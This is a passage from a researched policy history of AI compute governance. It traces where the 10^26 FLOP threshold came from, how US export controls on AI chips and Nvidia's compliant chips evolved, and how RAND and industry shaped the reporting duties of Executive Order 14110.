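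Other parts were unsolved research problems. Nobody had a reliable way to detect a forged transcript, and other researchers had already defeated an early method for a similar but easier task. A chip also could not detect whether it was training a model or running a climate simulation, so some chips would have to be exempt. The scheme also does not control finished models, which anyone can copy and run on ordinary graphics cards. Shavit presented it as a high-level design and a list of problems to solve, and no legislature could have enacted the whole scheme in 2023.

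### *Frontier AI Regulation* and the number 10^26

A rule on large training runs also has to define "large". In *Frontier AI Regulation*, released in July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues offered a number, but only as an example. The paper dealt with foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. It defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and enforcement, possibly including licences.

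Their definition was hard to apply because developers need to know whether the law covers a model before they train it, but nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. An appendix considers several solutions. One "simple approach" is to treat any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. They liked this approach because it is objective and a developer can work out in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. Compute is also expensive, so a company that exceeds the threshold can probably afford to comply.

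They then listed the problems:

- As algorithms improve, models below the line become more dangerous. The threshold could fall automatically according to newer models' test scores, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation.
- Someone could take an openly released model from just below the line and train it further. The law could impose minimal requirements on open release at a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.
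- Any definition would probably cover some harmless models.

An alternative was to regulate only models likely to outperform the best one already known to be safe. This would keep up with progress, but regulators would have to judge which design changes made a new model riskier, often using information that companies keep secret. The paper made no "definite recommendation".

The same appendix also suggests that a law could exempt every model below 10^26 FLOP, so that academics and small companies would know the rules did not apply to them. This exemption would leave open how to treat models above the threshold, whereas the appendix's first use of the figure is based on a presumption that they might be dangerous. Every model known in mid-2023 would have fallen below the threshold in either case. According to a footnote based partly on data from Epoch AI, 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million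 or more, in line with the rental estimates given earlier.

It is unclear whether this was the first published use of 10^26 as a possible legal threshold. The earlier papers described above did not propose it. Shavit's table includes a similar figure, 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, but as a forecast of what a trillion-parameter model would need. A number as round as 10^26 could easily have appeared elsewhere first. The paper was revised later in 2023, and President Biden's order used the same threshold on 30 October, so only a version from before that date could have been a source for the order.

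Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm. Four listed OpenAI (Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who also held university posts), two listed Google DeepMind (Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho), one listed Microsoft (Eric Horvitz) and one listed Cohere For AI (Sara Hooker). Another author, Shavit, did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Markus Anderljung was at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Others came from universities, policy institutes and the law firm Akin Gump.

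This mix of authors makes it difficult to treat research and industry as rival explanations for a threshold. If an official took 10^26 from the paper, the figure came from both academic research and people at companies the rule would cover. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that licences could concentrate power in the companies that obtained them, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may end up favouring it. A high threshold would spare most of the industry, but leading AI companies were the most likely to cross it.

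### The four properties of compute

The fullest statement of the case for compute governance came in February 2024. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute has four properties that data, algorithms and finished models mostly lack:

- It is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of chips in data centres that use a great deal of power.
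- It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas people can copy data and software freely.
- It is quantifiable, because developers and regulators can measure and report it.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, because a small number of companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the most advanced manufacturing equipment.

Very little of this was new in 2024. Hwang had already written that hardware was centralised, easy to monitor and hard to hide, and OpenAI had made the point about measurement. Sastry and colleagues credit Hwang as one of the first to see compute's significance. They added a systematic account of what governments could do with compute. They described twelve possible mechanisms, grouped under visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (influencing who gets compute) and enforcement. These range from required reports of training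 compute and an international chip registry to physical limits on how many chips a buyer can connect.

The third property, that compute "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", is weaker than it sounds. A cooperative developer can easily measure its compute, but Shavit's paper shows how elaborate a system it would take to verify an uncooperative developer's figure.

The paper warned that its proposals could do harm. Monitoring what people run on chips could threaten personal privacy and expose commercial or strategic secrets. Whoever controls the allocation of compute can also influence which AI systems exist and who builds them, which could concentrate power. The paper also doubted how much compute controls could achieve, since better algorithms would reduce the need for compute, small specialised models could still be dangerous, and controls would encourage smuggling and evasion.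 It recommended leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, developing monitoring methods that protect privacy, and using compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. It also recommended that governments regularly review the list of controlled technologies and add legal safeguards to every control. Its authors disagreed about which of the twelve mechanisms, if any, were desirable.

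The published paper cannot have caused the first rules. It appeared 16 months after the export controls of October 2022, more than three months after President Biden's order, and after European negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. A draft could have circulated earlier. Shavit's paper of March 2023 cites the work as forthcoming and summarises its argument about the properties of compute, so at least that argument existed before the order. The work could therefore have influenced the order, but the citation is not evidence that anyone drafting the order read it.

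The same people wrote much of this literature. Anderljung, Avin, Brundage, Hadfield and O'Keefe co-wrote the 2020 report, the 2024 paper and *Frontier AI Regulation*. Ten of the 2024 paper's 19 authors had also worked on the 2020 report, and five of the 19 listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Compute governance researchers therefore look much more like Haas's epistemic community than AI researchers as a whole do. The overlap also makes agreement among these papers weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

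### What a drafter could have used

The 10^26 example was the easiest to turn into law. It gave a type of model, a unit and a number, so a drafter could have copied the sentence from the appendix almost unchanged. However, Anderljung and colleagues thought the usual definition of a foundation model, which refers to "broad data", might be too vague for a regulation, and they had not written the formula for lowering the threshold over time.

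Reporting duties were also close to ready to be written into law. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed them, and Shavit had named them as one use for compute monitoring. A drafter would still have had to decide what companies must report, how often, and which existing law allowed the government to demand the reports. Shavit's proposal for a chip registry was fairly specific about what to record, but the registry needed several governments to cooperate.

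The other proposals gave anyone drafting a law much less to work with. Hwang had mentioned export controls but not specified any chips, although separate research on chip supply chains went further. The 2020 suggestion about cloud customers was only a sentence or two long. The monitoring Whittlestone and Clark proposed would not have needed a new legal duty, because officials were to rely on public information. Since then, *The Closing Window* (August 2026) has called for a law requiring companies to report their hardware stockpiles to governments.

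## Export controls on AI chips

Most of the research on chip supply chains came from CSET. Between 2019 and 2021, its analysts worked out which chipmaking machines the United States could refuse to sell to China, and which other countries would have to refuse too. In October 2022, BIS issued a rule that followed much of their advice on chipmaking equipment but went against their advice on AI chips.

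### The choke points

CSET's starting point was that nobody can make advanced chips without a few machines that only a handful of companies sell. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, found that three countries held more than 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment and six companies held 78 per cent. Supply was most concentrated in photolithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML was the only supplier of the most advanced type, extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost more than $100 million each. ASML and Nikon of Japan were the only suppliers of the next most advanced type.

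Engineers call each generation of chipmaking a "node" and label it in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Leading AI chips typically used the 16 nm node or smaller. Khan estimated that without foreign equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be limited to 90 nm at best. American and international control lists already covered lithography machines for 45 nm and below, but officials often granted licences to export them. Khan proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan start refusing those licences.

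*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) also argued that the order of controls mattered. If the United States blocked AI chips but kept selling chipmaking equipment, China would have both a reason to make its own chips and the means to do it. Flynn's example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. After American controls stopped Intel from supplying processors, Chinese engineers used a local design, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years. Flynn concluded that AI chips were "not yet a promising target" for export controls.

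CSET's most detailed recommendations came in Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which compared four places to set the limit on Chinese factories:

| Nodes under control | Cost of using chips outside the limit, relative to 5 nm chips | Projected Chinese equipment market affected, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
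| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm and below | Less than 2 times | None |

A limit at 45 nm would hold China back most, but equipment makers would lose the most sales. Khan thought a limit at 28 nm or 16 nm would stay effective for longer.

Khan wanted civilian buyers in China to keep buying advanced chips. The United States and its allies would deny them only to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and those working with the military. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, and Khan warned that broad controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. In one short passage, closer in purpose to the compute governance papers, Khan proposed that sellers report who buys advanced AI chips, so that governments could restrict developers whose unsafe practices might set off a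 race to the bottom on safety.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if it met two conditions:

- **Processing:** its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- **Interconnect:** it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

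Multiplying by the number of bits adjusts for precision, which the European Union's threshold does not do. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or with 300 trillion 16-bit operations. The interconnect condition matters for AI because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during a large training run.

Both limits closely match Nvidia's A100. The chip does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. According to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Chips as Currency*, the government had already told Nvidia in August 2022 that it needed a licence to sell China the A100, the H100 or any future chip roughly as advanced as the A100. The October rule turned that instruction into a formula that applied to every company.

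The rule also defined a supercomputer as a system that delivers at least 100 petaflops (10^17 FLOP/s) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. Anyone who knew that certain less advanced parts were going into such a machine in China needed a licence for those parts too. Scientists use 64-bit arithmetic to simulate physical systems such as nuclear explosions, whereas AI developers mostly train at 16 bits or fewer. The supercomputer definition therefore seems to come from older concerns about weapons design, unlike the chip formula, which was clearly written with AI in mind.

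For equipment, BIS controlled specific advanced tools and any American item bound for a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. It also required licences for Americans who helped such factories. Covington (2023), a law firm, gives the limit for processors as 16/14 nm or less. The rule is close to CSET's advice on equipment and far from it on chips:

| Subject | CSET's advice | The October 2022 rule |
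|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced Chinese factories | Presume that licences will be refused | Presumption of denial |
| Limit for processor factories | 28 nm or 16 nm | 16/14 nm |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt them, with conditions | Case-by-case review if the owner is from the United States or certain partner countries |
| Allies | Act together and avoid unilateral controls | The United States acted alone |
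| AI chips | Keep selling to civilian buyers | Presumption of denial across China |
| Chips made abroad with American technology | Control them only in cases of major risk, if allies will not cooperate | Controlled from the start |

US allies followed later, with Japan announcing equipment controls in May 2023 and the Netherlands in June, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*.

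### Nvidia's new chips and the 2023 revision

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by changing one. For the Chinese market it sold the A800, an A100 with a slower link, and later the H800, a similarly modified H100. Both kept the full 16-bit speed of the originals. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that BIS judged the chips to have "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (CSIS 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek later said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

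In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition. It kept the limit of 4,800 on a chip's score, now called total processing performance, and added performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Data-centre chips with a score of at least 1,600 also fell under the main control if their density was 5.92 or more.

The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density measure was meant to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The A100 covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia had divided it into three equal chips, each would have scored 1,664, well under 4,800, but all three would still have needed a licence because their density would have stayed at about 6.0. Nvidia would have had to divide it into four chips, each scoring 1,248, to avoid the licence requirement.

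BIS also created a second tier for weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, it covered chips with scores from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with scores of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could export some of these chips after notifying BIS. The revision applied to many countries besides China, partly to make it harder to route chips to China through them.

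Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits:

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (TFLOP/s) | Score | Link (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Licence needed |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Free | Licence needed |
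| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free |

The H20 scored 32 points below the second tier's main limit. Chips with that score were still controlled if their density reached 3.2, but the H20's was about 2.9. Because BIS had dropped the interconnect condition, Nvidia could give the H20 the same fast link as the H100.

### How much came from CSET

CSET's work passes the hoop test on timing, since all three briefs appeared more than a year before the rule. CSET also had access to policymakers through Jason Matheny, its founding director, and Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher, who both took White House jobs in 2021. Flynn thanked Matheny for help with the 2020 brief.

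The matching texts are weaker evidence of influence than they first appear. Suppose drafters who followed Khan were equally likely to choose 28 nm or 16 nm, and drafters working independently were equally likely to choose any of Khan's four limits. A match at 16 nm would then be twice as likely if they had followed Khan, which would raise even odds of influence to two to one. But chipmakers changed the shape of their transistors at about 16 nm, and in 2021 China's most advanced factories had only just reached 14 nm. Officials who wanted to stop China there would probably have chosen the same limit without reading anything from CSET. They also had a reason of their own to exempt foreign-owned factories, because companies from allied countries already had large plants in China and their governments would have objected to controls on them.

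CSET did not supply the chip parameters. Khan had described the chips by type, such as leading-edge GPUs for servers. The 2022 limits were based on the A100. For the 2023 revision, BIS (2023) says it "engaged extensively" with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. It also answered 43 public comments on the first rule.

The main rival explanation is that American officials were already heading towards such a rule for military reasons. They had taken many of the steps before CSET's advice could have mattered:

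- **February 2015:** BIS restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing organisations over suspected nuclear weapons work.
- **2018:** The Trump administration changed American trade policy on chips because of national security concerns, as Bown (2021) describes.
- **2019:** BIS listed five more Chinese supercomputing organisations in June. The Dutch government decided that year not to renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.
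- **2020:** The United States required licences for chips made for Huawei anywhere in the world with American equipment or software.

CSET's first brief on the subject is dated December 2019. According to an account published by American Moment, a conservative organisation in Washington, China hawks in the first Trump administration already saw American dominance in chip tools as a source of leverage. Khan cited the Huawei rule as evidence that controls on foreign-made chips could work, so on that point policy informed the research. All 28 Chinese organisations singled out in the 2022 rule had been on the American restricted list since 2021 or earlier.

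This history explains the supercomputer definition, the reach over foreign factories and some kind of equipment control well. It is less helpful in explaining why BIS stopped sales of AI chips to ordinary Chinese companies, because earlier measures had mostly named particular buyers. BIS said China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell who the real user was. The political aim had also changed. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible.

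CSET probably helped with the equipment half of the rule by giving officials a detailed list of tools, limits and partner countries for something many of them already wanted to do. Its influence on the chip half is much harder to argue. Officials may have absorbed the general idea that computing power decides who leads in AI, but they rejected the specific advice that came with it. Absorbing the general idea would be an example of what Weiss called enlightenment. Officials gave military and human-rights reasons for the rule and did not mention the danger that developers might neglect safety.

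### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS extended chip licensing to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Rule, which put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed largely shut out. The rule limited most other countries, about 120, to 790 million points of total processing performance each for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards the limit, and approved data-centre companies could exceed it.

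The rule also controlled model weights, the parameters of a finished model. A company needed a licence to send the weights of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more to most countries outside the allied group. BIS exempted weights that a developer had published, and the weights of closed models less capable than the best published one. The second exemption would loosen the control as open models improved, which was one way to address Anderljung and colleagues' concern that a fixed threshold would become outdated. BIS took the 10^26 figure from the 2023 executive order, so it is not separate evidence that research influenced the rule. Weights are easy to copy, so this control lacked one of the main advantages that researchers had claimed for compute.

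Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it. The administration said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The 2022 and 2023 controls on China remained in force.

### Chip sales to China since 2025

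The Trump administration at first tightened those controls. In April 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which had met every published limit, and the company reported a $5.5 billion loss. ITIF (2025), a think tank that favours wider technology exports, argued that the restriction went too far. It said that American chip companies need foreign revenue to pay for their next products, and that the restriction would speed up the growth of China's chip industry. The administration allowed H20 sales again that summer.

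In January 2026 BIS went further and issued a rule that lets companies apply to sell the H200 to China, with officials deciding each application on its merits. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, so its score is also about 15,800, more than three times the limit set in 2022. The limit still determines which chips need a licence, but a licence is now much easier to get.

A chip shortage has since given supporters of tight controls a new argument. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that American AI companies cannot get enough chips, and says that exports to China add to the computing power available to the Chinese Communist Party. The shortage weakens ITIF's point about revenue, since Nvidia can sell other customers the chips it does not send to China. It does not resolve Flynn's 2020 concern that China will replace the chips it cannot buy.

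Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the administration. The defence bill released on 8 December 2026 includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Jim Banks attached to the Senate's version in July. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the act would keep the most advanced chips from countries of concern for 18 months. For weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access, and it could no longer give blanket approvals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, told Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters that the bill would bar exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for 18 months. It would leave H200 exports to case-by-case approval.

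The MATCH Act, in the same bill, would push allies to restrict more sales to China of chipmaking tools, which Khan wrote about in 2019. McGuire said negotiators had softened the act, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy. Khan had suggested using American control over foreign-made chips to bargain with allies, and the act would apply similar pressure over equipment. In July, the Chinese government objected to all three chip measures, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

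Events outside the research helped the measures advance, much as Kingdon's account would predict. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the measures gained momentum after revelations about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information. The scandal can explain the measures' progress but not their contents, which were already in the Senate's version by then.

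The bill is not yet law. On 9 December it was due to go to the House Rules Committee and then to final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

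## The American reporting threshold of 2023

In October 2023, the same month BIS tightened its chip controls, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. One of its provisions required companies to report AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the government. The same number had appeared a few months earlier in congressional testimony and in *Frontier AI Regulation*. A think tank that had proposed it also helped the White House with the order's text. More is known about the origins of this threshold than about those of most compute rules, but the order's drafts are not public.

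### What section 4.2 required

The threshold is in section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The reports had to cover:

- training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected it against sophisticated threats;
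- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write guidance on testing. Until NIST did so, a company had to hand over the results of any tests it had run on four subjects: helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run these tests, and it attached no consequence to a bad result.

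The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in a wide range of contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform well at such tasks. Developers cannot apply that test before training, as Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions instead and to update them regularly. In the meantime, these thresholds applied:

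| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations |
| A computing cluster | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

By counting integer operations too, the order prevented developers from avoiding the threshold by training with whole numbers.

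Cluster owners had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, estimated that a cluster would reach the reporting threshold with about 50,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. That estimate uses Nvidia's highest advertised speed at that precision, 1,979 TFLOP/s, which assumes that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is 989 TFLOP/s and the threshold is about 101,000 chips. The order specified neither precision nor sparsity, so an owner could have defended either count.

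A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A developer with a smaller cluster could train a model using the same number of operations by running the cluster for longer, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

The biological threshold fitted the rest of the section badly. The law firm Morrison Foerster noticed that the thresholds applied to "any model" while the disclosures concerned only dual-use foundation models, and assumed that a model above either threshold would automatically count as one. But the order defined dual-use foundation models as trained on broad data and containing at least tens of billions of parameters. A model trained mainly on protein sequences has hardly been trained on broad data, and it could pass 10^23 operations with far fewer than ten billion parameters.

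### The Defense Production Act

A president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only if the Constitution or a law passed by Congress grants the power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, after the Korean War broke out, to give the president powers over industrial production for national defence. Congress has since reauthorised the act 53 times, and its definition of national defence now includes protecting critical infrastructure. One provision lets the government demand information from industry, and BIS had long used it to survey military suppliers.

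The act's authority to require reports on AI models was uncertain. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, called this use "very aggressive" and open to legal challenge, but did not expect a challenge because nearly all the companies affected were already working with the government on safety voluntarily. Blanchard thought using the act to stop an unsafe model would be "a stretch", but Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thought the powers were broad enough for the government to block a model's release or even order its deletion.

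The order left open what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed the tests. Helen Toner of CSET told Henshall that this was "totally unclear." She had attended a briefing at which a senior official said the president had told staff to find every lever and pull them all. By that account, officials were looking for any existing law that would let them act without Congress.

### Where 10^26 appeared before the order

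RAND, a large non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, put forward several of the order's main ideas in 2023. Its president was Jason Matheny, formerly of CSET and the White House. In March, he asked senators to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for, but gave no figure for a threshold (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*).

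Matheny's April testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was much more specific. It recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. It suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips for clusters, 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs and 100 billion parameters for models. In June, Matheny's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) changed the training-run threshold to 10^26 operations and kept the other two.

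The change of unit makes the drop look bigger than it was. If an operation at 16-bit precision counts as sixteen bit operations, as in BIS's formula for chips, then 10^27 bit operations are about 6 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision, or 1.25 × 10^26 at 8-bit precision. The June figure probably expressed roughly the same amount of computing more simply.

| Date in 2023 | Document | Compute figure | What would apply above it |
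|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Matheny, Senate testimony | None | Tracking of hardware, with no threshold |
| 19 April | Matheny, Senate testimony | 10^27 bit operations | Reports under the Defense Production Act |
| 22 June | Matheny, House testimony | 10^26 operations | Reports |
| July | *Frontier AI Regulation* | 10^26 FLOP, as an example | A presumption that the model could be dangerous |
| 21 July | Commitments by seven AI companies | None | Testing and information-sharing for models beyond those already released |
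| 19 September | Alstott, Senate testimony | 10^26 operations | Security procedures |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Reports |

Matheny gave the figure to Congress before *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, so the figure was already public and the drafters could have found it outside the paper. The paper may have taken the figure from Matheny, or he may have taken it from the paper, which had 24 authors and must have circulated as a draft for some time. RAND may have seen a draft. The two may also not have borrowed from each other at all.

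### Alstott's six recommendations and the order

Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked on technology and national security at the White House, testified six weeks before Biden signed the order. His testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), made six recommendations, two of them about gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order.

A year later, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to demand an account of RAND's role. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz asserted that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The two texts do not support this:

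| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 of the order contained | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters, for example those with over 10,000 advanced chips, must report them, secure them and identify customers who run very large jobs | Owners must report clusters above 10^20 operations per second. There is no security standard, and customer reporting is planned only for foreign customers | Partial |
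| Developers of powerful models, perhaps those above 10^26 operations, must follow security procedures to prevent theft | Developers above 10^26 operations must report what security they have | Same number, weaker duty |
| Independent assessors must review frontier models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers must report the results of red-team tests. There is no independent review and no stated power to hold a model back | Slight |
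| Companies and government get a safe harbour in which to share safety problems | There is no safe harbour. An advisory board gives advice on AI security | None |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must identify their customers | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers, and researchers with federal funding must buy from sellers that follow it | Partial |
| Sellers must screen genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | The same framework covers the screening of sequences, with no set length | Partial |

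The order covered five of Alstott's six subjects but adopted none of the recommendations in full. Alstott wanted companies to secure their models and submit to outside assessment, but the order only required them to report what they had done. The legal basis probably explains much of this difference. Blanchard considered even demanding information under the Defense Production Act aggressive, and a system for holding back unsafe models would have needed much stronger authority.

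The cluster thresholds also differ. Ten thousand H100s perform about 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a tenth of the order's threshold. Matheny's example of 1,000 chips was lower still. If the White House had copied RAND's public proposals, the cluster threshold would have been much lower.

Even the matches on gene synthesis are weaker evidence of RAND's influence than they appear. The government already had guidance on the subject, which the order told officials to incorporate where appropriate, so it did not need RAND to suggest a policy.

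### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023 the news outlet Politico reported that RAND had also worked on the text of the order. According to the summary of the article in Cruz's letter, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz also wrote that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with drafting it.

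RAND described a smaller role. According to the letter, its spokesperson said the work consisted of initial recommendations for some of the provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

Cruz was attacking both the order and RAND, and his letter is an unreliable source on the order's purpose. It describes section 4 as a plan to control speech, but the reporting duties concern weapons, hacking and the theft of models. RAND's description does confirm that it contributed to the text. The two accounts differ on how much RAND wrote, though both could be true, since a written draft can also be an initial recommendation. Neither establishes how much of RAND's work survived in the final order.

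In Collier's terms, the claim that RAND influenced section 4 easily passes its hoop tests, because RAND had published the main ideas months earlier and its staff had direct access to the drafters. The reported drafts are close to smoking-gun evidence that RAND participated. They are much weaker evidence that RAND persuaded the White House to require reports at all, because officials may have asked former colleagues for help with a policy they had already chosen.

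Matheny's April testimony is better evidence on that point than the shared number. It proposed using the Defense Production Act to require reports on clusters, training runs and trained models, and six months later the order did the same. A drafter working alone would be less likely to produce that combination than to pick a round number. Officials could still have reached it independently, because the Biden administration had already used the act for other purposes, such as increasing the supply of baby formula, and they were searching for any power they could use.

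### Other explanations for the number

The White House also wanted the threshold to miss existing models but probably catch the next generation of leading ones, according to Paul Scharre of CNAS. Scharre, who attended the briefing before the order's release, told Henshall that an official had explained this. The account is second-hand, but Scharre had no obvious reason to invent it, and it fits the arithmetic.

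Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, the most capable model then available to the public, had taken about a fifth of 10^26 operations to train. The threshold, 10^26, was the next power of ten. Epoch AI also estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months. At that rate, the largest runs would go from GPT-4's level to the threshold in about 14 months.

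Alstott had used similar reasoning, describing 10^26 as "several times larger than any AI system made before". The shared number is weak evidence of copying, because anyone who wanted a round figure just beyond GPT-4 would have arrived at it. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls the threshold arbitrary. That is fair if it means that nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26, but the official gave a clear reason for choosing that number over 10^25 or 10^27.

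The threshold may also have come from companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that both AI laboratories and scholars had supported a compute threshold. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for international inspection of AI projects above some threshold of capability or resources such as compute, but gave no number. Companies may have privately proposed one to the White House.

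The commitments of July 2023 influenced the order more clearly. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models for biological and other weapons risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of tool use, and self-replication. The order required test results on the same four subjects in the same sequence, leaving out only the social harms, such as bias, that came last in the companies' list. This match is much harder to explain by chance than a shared power of ten. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than those already released, and named GPT-4 as an example of a released model. The White House had therefore decided by July to exempt existing models, and the compute threshold let it express that exemption as a number.

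The reporting rules probably came from several sources. The White House seems to have taken the topics for testing and the exemption for existing models from its agreement with the companies. RAND's work probably contributed the requirement to report clusters and training runs, and perhaps the idea of using the Defense Production Act to impose it. Researchers had established training compute as the obvious unit long before drafting began.

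The public documents do not show who first wrote 10^26 into a draft, or whether that person had read Matheny's testimony or *Frontier AI Regulation*. They also give no source for the lower biological threshold or the cluster threshold of 10^20, neither of which appears in the 2023 testimony of Matheny or Alstott or in *Frontier AI Regulation*. RAND staff may have proposed all these numbers in their unpublished drafts, or government scientists may have worked them out. An early draft with dated comments would probably answer most of these questions.

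### From a survey to a proposed rule

The 90 days ended in late January 2024. The White House then announced that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to make developers report. BIS began with a pilot survey of companies, but the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", and a survey collects information only once.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify BIS if it was doing any of the listed activities or planned to within six months, and then answer questions about them. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

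| | The order's interim conditions | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
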